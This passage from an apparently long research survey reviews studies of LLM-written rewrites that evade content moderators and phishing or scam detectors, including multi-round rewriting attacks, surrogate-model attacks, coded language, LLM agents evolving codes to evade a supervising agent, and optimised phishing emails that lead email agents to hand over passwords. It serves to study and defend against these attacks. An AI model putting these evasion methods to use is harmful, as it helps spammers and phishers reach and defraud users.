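| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 76% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 80% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 68% |

Jian and colleagues calculate success over all posts, including those the target missed before any rewriting. The last column excludes those posts, which brings it closer to the usual attack success rate. Its figures are minimums because the calculation assumes that every post missed at first also counted as a success at the end.

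The other targets were three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each with and without extra training on moderation data. The attack succeeded on 91.2% of posts on average. Most of the gap in success rate between small and large models comes from the abuse category, where the attack averaged 95.3% against the small models and 62.5% against the large ones. In the other four categories, the difference was 2 to 10 percentage points. The small models differ from the large ones in size as well as openness, so the result is little evidence of whether openness itself makes a model weaker.

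Extra training on 5,000 real posts, half of them harmful, was the only defence tested, and it hardly helped. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% on Qwen3-4B but rose slightly on the other two models. The training posts did not come from the attack, so training on the attack's own rewrites might work better.

The choice of attacking model made a much bigger difference. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded on 73.0% of posts with DeepSeek in the attacking roles, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused, wrote harmless versions or returned warnings for 79% of requests. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the posts without rewriting, so 12 rounds with Qwen3-32B raised the success rate by less than three percentage points. Part of the difference between attacking models may come from the ratings, because each model judged its own rewrites.

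### Whether people still recognise the harm

To check the ratings, human annotators judged 438 rewrites that had passed the target. They found harmful intent in 84% of the rewrites DeepSeek had accepted and 77% of those it had rejected, so the rating barely separates harmful rewrites from harmless ones.

Jian and colleagues call their success rate a conservative lower bound because DeepSeek rejected many rewrites that people still found harmful, but DeepSeek also accepted some that people did not find harmful. If the same shares hold for the seven large models, the accepted rewrites account for about 67 percentage points of genuine success (84% of 80.3%). The remaining 19.7% of posts could add at most 15 points, and only if all of them had passed the target. The true rate would then be between 67% and 82%, with the reported 80.3% near the top of that range.

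Readers on a platform also have less information than DeepSeek, because they don't see the original next to the rewrite. The first instruction requires only that a person who has seen the original can recognise its connection to the rewrite.

The rules for the target and the rating also conflict on traffic diversion. Under the target's instructions, a post counts as a violation only if it gives an identifiable way to make contact. The rating can still credit a promotional post that doesn't, so a target may lose points for following its instructions.

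### Characters, words and sentences in HateBench

The search programs in *HateBench*, published in January 2025, revise each text separately and need the detector's confidence scores. The 120 texts they revised come from a larger benchmark. To build it, Shen and colleagues had six LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write about 34 identity groups, with and without jailbreak prompts. After labelling the results and removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful.

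They first tested eight detectors on the unaltered texts. Google's Perspective had an F1 score of 0.878 on GPT-3.5's texts but only 0.621 on GPT-4's. Many of the errors were false alarms, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4's hate speech was harder to detect. Perspective correctly classified only 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 82% of GPT-3.5's, and 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained swearing.

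The table extends the earlier comparison of TextFooler and paraphrasing to all five attacks. Each range covers the three target detectors (Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and TweetHate).

| Attack | What it changes | Success rate | Equally hateful | Product | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 73–78% | 76–88% | 59–64% | 82–126 |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | 78–85% | 85–100% | 72–78% | 131–194 |
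| PWWS | Words | 88–93% | 71–83% | 67–75% | 456–504 |
| TextFooler | Words | 97–98% | 73–93% | 71–90% | 207–329 |
| Paraphrase | Sentences | 82–94% | 35–44% | 29–42% | 11–19 |

Word substitution fooled the detectors most often. Character changes fooled them less often, although they mostly kept the texts hateful. When the judgements of hatefulness are included, TextBugger, which mixes typos with synonyms, did about as well as PWWS or better, with less than half the queries. Each judgement is based on at most 30 texts, so small differences mean little.

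### Attacking a copy of the detector

A platform might notice hundreds of similar submissions, so Shen and colleagues also tried attacking a surrogate, which is a local copy of the detector. The attacker submits a large set of texts to the detector, records its outputs and fine-tunes BERT or RoBERTa to reproduce them. The attacker then runs TextFooler against the surrogate, which can be queried without limit, and sends only the finished text to the real detector.

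The copies agreed with their targets on 93–96% of test texts, but many of the adversarial examples did not transfer to the targets. TextFooler's success rate fell from 97–98% in the direct attack to 33–50% with a RoBERTa copy and 21–38% with a BERT copy. Using the RoBERTa copy's gradients to choose the changes added 2 to 5 percentage points.

Training the copy took about 5,800 queries to the target, after which the attack needed one query per text instead of 207 to 329. The copy therefore saves queries after roughly 20 to 30 texts. An attacker can also train the copy on fewer texts and accept a lower success rate. With 100 training texts, the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate gave a success rate of 23%, compared with 50% for the full set.

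The 13- to 21-fold efficiency gain in the abstract is in time, not queries. It applies to Perspective and Moderation, which the researchers could reach only over the internet. TweetHate ran on their own hardware, and attacking its RoBERTa copy took slightly longer than attacking TweetHate directly (2.0 seconds per text versus 1.8).

Shen and colleagues took the attacked texts and the copy's training texts from the same benchmark and do not mention keeping the two sets separate. A copy trained on less similar texts might produce examples that transfer less well.

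### The 2026 repetition

Becker and colleagues repeated the study in 2026, sending the same requests and jailbreak prompts to the original six models and three others. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b wrote no hateful texts, and GPT-3.5 wrote 455, down from 1,079. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 1,253 in 1,836 attempts, more than any other model. OpenAI's models now largely resist two known jailbreaks, but an attacker can use a different model. GPT-5-mini labelled the texts this time and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of 900.

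The attacks themselves were reproducible. On the original 120 texts, eight of the 12 success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were within one percentage point of those in the first study, and the other four were within five.

With 120 newly drawn texts from the same benchmark, these success rates were about six points lower on average. Becker and colleagues attribute this partly to how texts were selected for the first study. Texts qualified if OpenAI's Moderation scored them above 0.055 for hatefulness, but any score below 0.37 counted as an evasion in the attacks. Six of the 120 texts therefore counted as harmless to Moderation before anyone had changed them. The low inclusion threshold may also have admitted milder texts that more easily evaded the other two detectors, though with samples this small, some of the difference could be chance.

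OpenAI had meanwhile replaced its Moderation model, and the repetition used the new model's September 2024 version. On the original texts, success fell from 73% to 71% for DeepWordBug, from 83% to 77% for TextBugger, from 90% to 86% for PWWS and from 94% to 92% for paraphrasing. TextFooler's success rose slightly, except when it had to leave identity words unchanged. Becker and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.37 for both models, although the models may scale their scores differently. Without matched false positive rates, it is hard to tell whether the new model is more robust or just flags more texts.

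Attacks on copies also worked again. With RoBERTa copies, the success rate on the original texts was 40% for Perspective, 27% for the new Moderation model and 60% for TweetHate.

### What people's disguises add

Jian and colleagues present their rewrites as following human strategies, but their experiments don't show how much those strategies contribute. The first instruction they publish lists only broad techniques, such as sound-alikes and metaphor. They say the experts' notes helped form the starting instructions, but they never ran the attack without those notes. Since the experts also wrote down each post's plain meaning, the researchers could have started from the plain versions and compared human strategies with ones the model invented.

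*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is an older study that offers a more direct comparison, though it used a fixed algorithm instead of an LLM. It extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from real online text and used them to attack classifiers. The attacks fooled BERT about 83% of the time and RoBERTa 91%. Human evaluators rated the results 50% higher than TextBugger's for preserving meaning and 40% higher for resembling human writing.

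Offensive posts that people disguise themselves, without automated search, also get past newer models. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 250 offensive posts from the Chinese platform RedNote in which users had replaced words with similar-sounding ones, along with 250 harmless posts containing similar replacements. GPT-4o missed 56% of the offensive posts, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, missed 46%. The models had the most trouble when users replaced one Chinese character with another, and much less when they used Latin letters. Guo and colleagues argue that earlier tests, which made such replacements by rule, were too predictable.

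GPT-4o did worse when asked to reason step by step, missing 63% of the offensive posts. It did better when it also received the text in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese pronunciation, which makes sound-alikes easier to spot. It then missed 50%, with nine false alarms instead of six.

LLMs can also invent their own codes to evade moderation. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024), LLM agents had to pass information to each other while a supervisor agent policed the conversation. Over successive rounds, they got better at evading the supervisor and at conveying the information accurately. However, the readers were also LLMs, so the simulation cannot show whether people would understand the codes.

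Rewording that hides a text's meaning from a detector may also hide it from readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured this with 20 false statements about COVID-19, altered using seven types of strategy taken from a study of human usage. On average, GPT-4o-mini failed to recognise half of the statements as false once they contained 2.7 code words, compared with 4.4 altered words for ordinary paraphrasing. But with a single code word, the model could recover the original word in only 40% of cases, while it could usually recover words whose spelling had been changed.

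Fillies and colleagues used language models as both the detectors and the readers. People who already share a code would probably understand it much better than a model would. This may be the main advantage of strategies taken from a real community, since a code invented by a model has to be understandable to readers who have never seen it.

### One submission or many

The rise from 38.4% to 80.3% in EvoHarmBench suggests that one-shot tests badly understate a detector's weakness, but repetition explains only part of the rise. The 38.4% figure is for users' unedited posts, so the rise also includes the effect of the model's first rewrite. Jian and colleagues plot success by round but don't state the first-round figures. They describe a rapid rise in the early rounds, then a plateau.

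The attack's success is also measured on the same posts used to choose its best instruction. Testing on posts held back from each cluster would have shown whether an instruction works on new messages, which is what a spammer needs.

EvoHarmBench's transfer test gives a better idea of how much feedback from the target helps. EvoHarmBench took finished rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them once to the other two models. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% on the model they were developed against. The three models missed only 32% to 37% of the users' original posts, so the result of a one-shot test depends heavily on how much work went into the text beforehand.

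For some kinds of content, a one-shot test can entirely miss a detector's weakness to repeated rewriting. The seven large models caught every original post in a cluster that directed users to social media contacts, but after 12 rounds of rewriting, an average of 94% of the rewrites evaded detection. In a cluster promoting gambling platforms, the evasion rate rose from zero to 86%.

One-shot tests are still useful for estimating how much of the disguised content already in circulation gets past a detector. EvoHarmBench also contains no harmless posts, so a detector that blocked everything would get a perfect result.

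A real platform has other ways to stop a persistent attacker. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which an automatic detector screens posts first and can send uncertain cases to human reviewers. Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker, since 12 rounds on a cluster of 25 posts in EvoHarmBench would mean about 300 similar submissions. Shen and colleagues recommend that platforms watch for such series, but neither they nor Jian and colleagues tested this defence. An attacker could try to avoid it by spreading the posts over many accounts.

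## Attacker agents in phishing and scam detection

Jian and colleagues found that training three small models on ordinary moderation data hardly helped against rewritten posts. Phishing researchers have tried training detectors on the attacker's output instead. The sender of a phishing message poses as someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank or an employer, to obtain a password, a payment or a click. In *MultiPhishGuard*, Xue, Spero and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the attacker and the detectors.

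### Three detecting agents and one attacker

Three agents examine different parts of each email. The text agent reads the body, the URL agent inspects the links, and the metadata agent checks the headers, including the sender's address and the records that help to show whether the email really came from that domain. Each agent gives a verdict, a confidence level and its reasons. If $p_i$ is the probability of phishing according to agent $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that agent's vote, the email's score is

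$$y=w_{\text{text}}\,p_{\text{text}}+w_{\text{URL}}\,p_{\text{URL}}+w_{\text{meta}}\,p_{\text{meta}}.$$

The weights add up to 1 and vary from email to email. A separate program sets them using features such as the number of links, the sender's reputation and the agents' confidence. The program is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final classification.

Suppose an attacker has reworded a phishing email so well that the text agent gives it a phishing probability of 0.2, while the URL agent gives 0.9 and the metadata agent 0.8. If the text, URL and metadata agents have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the combined score is 0.66. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it is 0.46, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would let the email through.

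The attacker agent writes variants of existing emails. It can replace words with synonyms, restructure sentences, add or remove phrases, swap letters for lookalikes, or change the subject line and format. It also rewrites legitimate emails to look slightly suspicious while remaining harmless. The detecting agents classify the variants, and the attacker uses their mistakes to refine its next attempts.

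This training changes the weights but not GPT-4o, so it can't teach the text agent to recognise a disguised request. It can only teach the system when to rely on the links and headers instead. That may still be useful, because rewording often leaves those parts unchanged. In the example Xue and colleagues give, the attacker reworded the message but kept the sender's address and the link.

### Results with and without the attacker

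The test used 979 phishing emails, from 2007 and 2024, and 3,000 legitimate ones from older public collections. The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part and with two simpler detectors.

| Detector | Phishing emails missed | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPhishGuard | 2 (0.20%) | 82 (2.73%) |
| Without the attacker agent | 12 (1.23%) | 180 (6.00%) |
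| With fixed weights | 8 (0.82%) | 174 (5.80%) |
| Without the URL agent | 20 (2.04%) | 340 (11.33%) |
| Without the metadata agent | 28 (2.86%) | 175 (5.83%) |
| One GPT-4o agent for the whole email | 6 (0.61%) | 614 (20.47%) |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 16 (1.63%) | 154 (5.13%) |

After training with the attacker agent, the detector caught ten more phishing emails and raised 98 fewer false alarms. Most of the benefit was therefore in recognising legitimate emails, perhaps because the attacker also supplied harmless emails that looked suspicious. Without those variants, learning the weights was no better than fixing them in advance at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

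Xue and colleagues conclude that the attacker agent makes the system more robust to evasive phishing. But they ran this comparison on ordinary public emails, not reworded ones, so it doesn't measure robustness to rewording. They also don't mention keeping the training and test emails separate.

### The same messages rewritten three ways

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested rewritten emails in *SoK*, a review of LLM-generated phishing that they have since expanded. They rewrote each of 1,600 phishing messages using three published methods. One mainly replaces words with synonyms, another follows MultiPhishGuard's rules for its attacker agent, and the third lets an LLM rewrite the message fairly freely as long as names and other entities stay consistent.

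*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rephrase phishing emails in a calm, professional tone while keeping their requests for the same information. Every detector tested became less accurate, including Gmail's spam filter and five LLMs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

Chen and colleagues tested ten detectors as released, without further training. They did not include MultiPhishGuard. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which accounts for both missed phishing and false alarms. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one no better than chance. The table shows the six detectors that scored above 0.15 on at least one of the two methods.

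| Detector | MCC after synonym replacement | MCC after free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| XGBoost | 0.17 | 0.00 |

SecureNet and PhishingV3 were the most robust, although free rewriting substantially lowered both their scores. ScamLLM went from moderately useful to useless. The other four detectors scored between −0.11 and 0.13 on both methods, so we can learn little from them about the effect of rewriting.

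SpamAssassin, a long-established open-source filter, did better after free rewriting than after synonym replacement. Of the three methods, MultiPhishGuard's rules did the least harm to SpamAssassin (0.43) and to two other filters, Rspamd (0.32) and SpamScanner (0.15). An attacker agent that follows those rules may therefore be a fairly weak opponent to train against, at least for filters of this type.

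The source messages were the same throughout, so the differences in what the detectors caught come from the rewriting. It is less certain that every missed message was a successful evasion. After free rewriting, the messages that SecureNet or PhishingV3 missed were 32 to 39 percentage points less likely than those they caught to contain wording that asks the reader to submit information, and 36 to 38 points less likely to refer to logging in or to an account.

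Chen and colleagues state that the rewriting preserved the phishing intent, but they report no check by human readers. Some of the missed messages may have contained requests in words that the list of typical phrases didn't cover, and others may no longer have contained a request.

### Scams that GPT-4 toned down

Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, had GPT-4 rewrite 126 scam messages about romance, finance and jobs. GPT-4 removed typical warning signs, made the tone more neutral and added a few credible details. The researchers then tested three models from 2023 and 2024 with a few labelled examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy, followed by the share of scams each model caught.

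| Model | Original scams | Rewritten scams | Rewritten scams, with rewritten examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% / 82% | 79% / 67% | 83% / 77% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69% / 85% | 68% / 72% | 70% / 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% / 85% | 62% / 70% | 59% / 73% |

Accuracy fell by one to eight percentage points, but the share of scams caught fell by 13 to 15 points. Claude's accuracy hardly changed because it also raised fewer false alarms on the second test. Showing the models rewritten examples helped GPT-3.5 and Claude. With these examples, Llama caught slightly more scams but raised so many more false alarms that its accuracy fell.

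GPT-4 did not always preserve the content. In one loan offer, it changed the interest rate from 2% to a range of 2% to 8% and added a New York location for the lender. These changes would not matter to a scammer, because the loan is fake.

### What fine-tuning and voting recovered

In *Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), most of the same team tried to improve the weakest of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, by fine-tuning it on 20,000 messages, divided equally among ordinary scams, altered scams and harmless messages. Simple programs made some of the alterations by swapping in WordNet synonyms, deleting words at random or shuffling sentences. An automatic rewriter made the rest, using almost the same guidelines that GPT-4 had followed for the test messages.

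Four small conventional classifiers also process each message first. If all four give it the same label, the system uses that label. Otherwise, the fine-tuned Llama classifies the message. This reduced the average time per message from 1.91 to 0.83 seconds on a laptop.

| Detector, tested on rewritten scams | Accuracy | Share of alarms that were correct | Scams caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with rewritten examples | 59% | 51% | 73% |
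| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 87% | 89% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned Llama with voting | 90% | 95% | 85% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the recovery. Voting raises the share of scams caught by only three more percentage points, or about four messages if the test used all 126 rewritten scams.

*Scam Shield* gives GPT-3.5's accuracy as 78%, but the 2024 paper reported 83% for what appears to be the same test. Using the earlier figure also reduces the fine-tuned Llama's lead over GPT-3.5 from nine points to four. One of the four classifiers, k-nearest neighbours, reached 86% accuracy by itself, even though it only labels a message according to the most similar messages in its training data.

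K-nearest neighbours would do especially well if the training data contained close copies of the test messages, and the two sets do seem to overlap. Chang and colleagues give a short, harmless email about a meeting as an example of their training data, and the 2024 paper gives the same email as an example of the dataset they later used for testing.

The rewriting instructions applied only to scams, so the detector may also have learned to recognise LLM writing, as fake-news detectors did on WELFake. MultiPhishGuard's attacker avoids this problem because it also rewrites legitimate emails.

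### Training on one attacker, facing another

*Scam Shield* shows that a detector can learn to recognise rewrites made under nearly the same guidelines as those in its training data. This is a common result. For example, *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites a study in which adversarial training raised the F1 score of a BERT phishing classifier from 86.2% to 91.7%. Operators also want to know whether such training helps against attackers who use a different model or method.

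A detector's performance can depend on which LLM wrote the phishing messages. Chen and colleagues kept the prompts and generation procedure the same and changed only the LLM. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the messages written by DeepSeek, while XGBoost caught 87.8%. XGBoost's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on that set was only 0.20, however, so it must also have raised many false alarms. SecureNet's MCC was 0.64 on messages written by Llama or Ministral, 0.35 on those from GPT-5.4 (a 2026 model), and 0.19 on those from Claude.

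These detectors had no extra training on any of the attackers, so the experiment doesn't test adversarial training directly. It does show that the signs a detector relies on may be common in one LLM's phishing and much less common in another's. For example, direct links or page instructions appeared in 84% of Gemini's messages and 37% of GPT's, so a detector trained on Gemini's messages could easily learn to expect them.

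There is some evidence that detectors can still catch phishing emails written by LLMs. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), Chen and colleagues describe a detector that asks LLMs about signs of persuasion and deception in an email, then gives the answers to a simple classifier. The classifier was trained only on traditional phishing and harmless emails, but it still reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 LLM-written spear-phishing emails, which are aimed at a particular person. It apparently recognised the manipulation in these emails, which is harder to remove than a typical phrase. However, nobody had optimised the emails to evade that detector.

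Researchers could use the 1,600 messages that Chen and colleagues rewrote to train a detector on one method's rewrites and test it on rewrites from the other two. They could keep some source messages out of training so that the detector couldn't rely on remembering them. None of these papers reports such a test, so at best they show protection against attackers whose methods the detector has already seen.

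### Emails optimised against an agent

LLMs now also manage inboxes, where they can act on a phishing email as well as misclassify it. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, October 2026) tested six email agents built on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each agent received an email and chose an action, such as reporting or archiving it, replying, clicking a link or providing information. It could also draft a reply. The researchers recorded these choices but didn't carry them out.

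All six agents detected every phishing email from the public collections and complied with none of them. Those collections date largely from the 2000s and may well have been in the models' training data.

Tan and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new emails, in which fictional colleagues ask for passwords and access keys. They improved the writer's instructions with a search called PhishOpt. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 makes one change to the instructions, based on how the target agent has responded so far. Another copy of Opus rejects the change if a sample of the resulting emails is unrealistic. Otherwise, the target agent processes a fresh batch, about half of it harmless, and the search keeps the new instructions only if they raise the score

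$$J=0.5\,(1-D)+0.3\,C+0.2\,(1-F_1).$$

$D$ is the share of phishing emails the agent detects, $C$ is the share it complies with, and $F_1$ also accounts for false alarms. The best instructions against Qwen3.7-Plus lowered $D$ to 0 and raised $C$ to 0.83. With no phishing detected, $F_1$ counts as 0, so $J=0.5+0.25+0.2=0.95$.

PhishOpt writes new emails instead of rewording existing ones, so its emails are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. The table gives the share of phishing emails each agent detected and then the share it complied with.

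| Agent | Starting instructions | Optimised against this agent | Optimised against the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 92% / 8% | 0% / 83% | 17–92% / 8–58% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% / 8% | 17% / 58% | 25–67% / 17–33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% / 0% | 17% / 25% | 50–83% / 0–25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% / 0% | 45% / 9% | 50–91% / 0–17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 64–100% / 0–18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

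Each percentage is based on only about a dozen phishing emails. The figures in the third column also come from the best of up to 25 rounds, so they are partly due to luck. A new batch of emails written from the same instructions would probably be somewhat less effective against the detectors, but probably not by enough to eliminate Qwen's result.

### Missing an email and obeying it

Grok failed to detect 83% of the emails optimised against it but complied with only 25%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 55% and 9%. An agent can fail to set an email aside and still do no harm, for example if it replies without giving a password. Conversely, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of nine further agents that Tan and colleagues tested, detected all 11 phishing emails in one batch but drafted an unsafe reply to one of them, a mistake that a filter that only labels emails can't make.

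Compliance is also the more reliable of the two measures. Tan and colleagues count an email as detected if the agent reports it, archives it, ignores it or unsubscribes. But archiving is also a sensible response to many harmless emails, such as a project update that needs no answer. In one batch of 20 emails, 11 of them phishing and nine harmless, Claude Opus 4.8 took one of these four actions on every email. It reported four of the harmless ones.

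Claude Sonnet 5's perfect record needs the same caution. Its score of 0.067 on the emails optimised against it implies that about half of the emails it set aside were harmless. About half of each batch was harmless, so it must have set aside nearly everything. It also never handed over a secret, which is more impressive, although an agent that archived the whole inbox would achieve that too.

### Which emails transfer

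Emails optimised against one agent often fooled others. For example, emails optimised against Grok got past Qwen 83% of the time, and Qwen complied with 58% of them. In general, the results depended more on which agent received the emails than on which agent they were optimised against.

Twenty-five rounds of optimisation against Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved nothing, but it missed 36% of the emails optimised against Qwen and complied with 18%. A target that makes no mistakes gives the search almost no information about what to change. An attacker may therefore do better by optimising emails against a weaker agent, and an operator who sees a direct attack fail can't conclude that the agent is safe.

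To find out what the emails had in common, Tan and colleagues had an LLM label 180 of them by persuasion technique. Agents were more likely to miss emails that presented the request as part of work already under way, and less likely to miss urgent ones. The correlations were weak (0.24 and −0.20), but a small experiment supports them. In it, the researchers used the labels to write one set of instructions for all targets. GPT-5.4 detected 25% of the resulting emails. It detected 58% when the instructions left out the appeal to existing commitments, and 100% when they used authority and urgency instead. This fits what Afane and colleagues found with a calm tone two years earlier.

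Under the shared instructions, five of the nine additional agents, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected at least 91% of the phishing emails and complied with at most 9%. The other four, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max, detected at most 9% and complied with 45% to 91%.

Optimisation seems to have mattered little for three of those four detectors. The instructions optimised against Claude Sonnet 5 had hardly improved on the starting version by PhishOpt's own score, yet Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max detected at most 8% of the emails these instructions produced, while GPT-5-mini detected 67%.

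All the agents had the same general instruction to manage an inbox, and a different instruction might change their ranking. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that email agents can miss more than 97% of phishing when someone has optimised their standing instructions to make them fail. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether better instructions, or training on PhishOpt's emails, would protect the weaker agents. Testing this would require running the search again on the protected agent.
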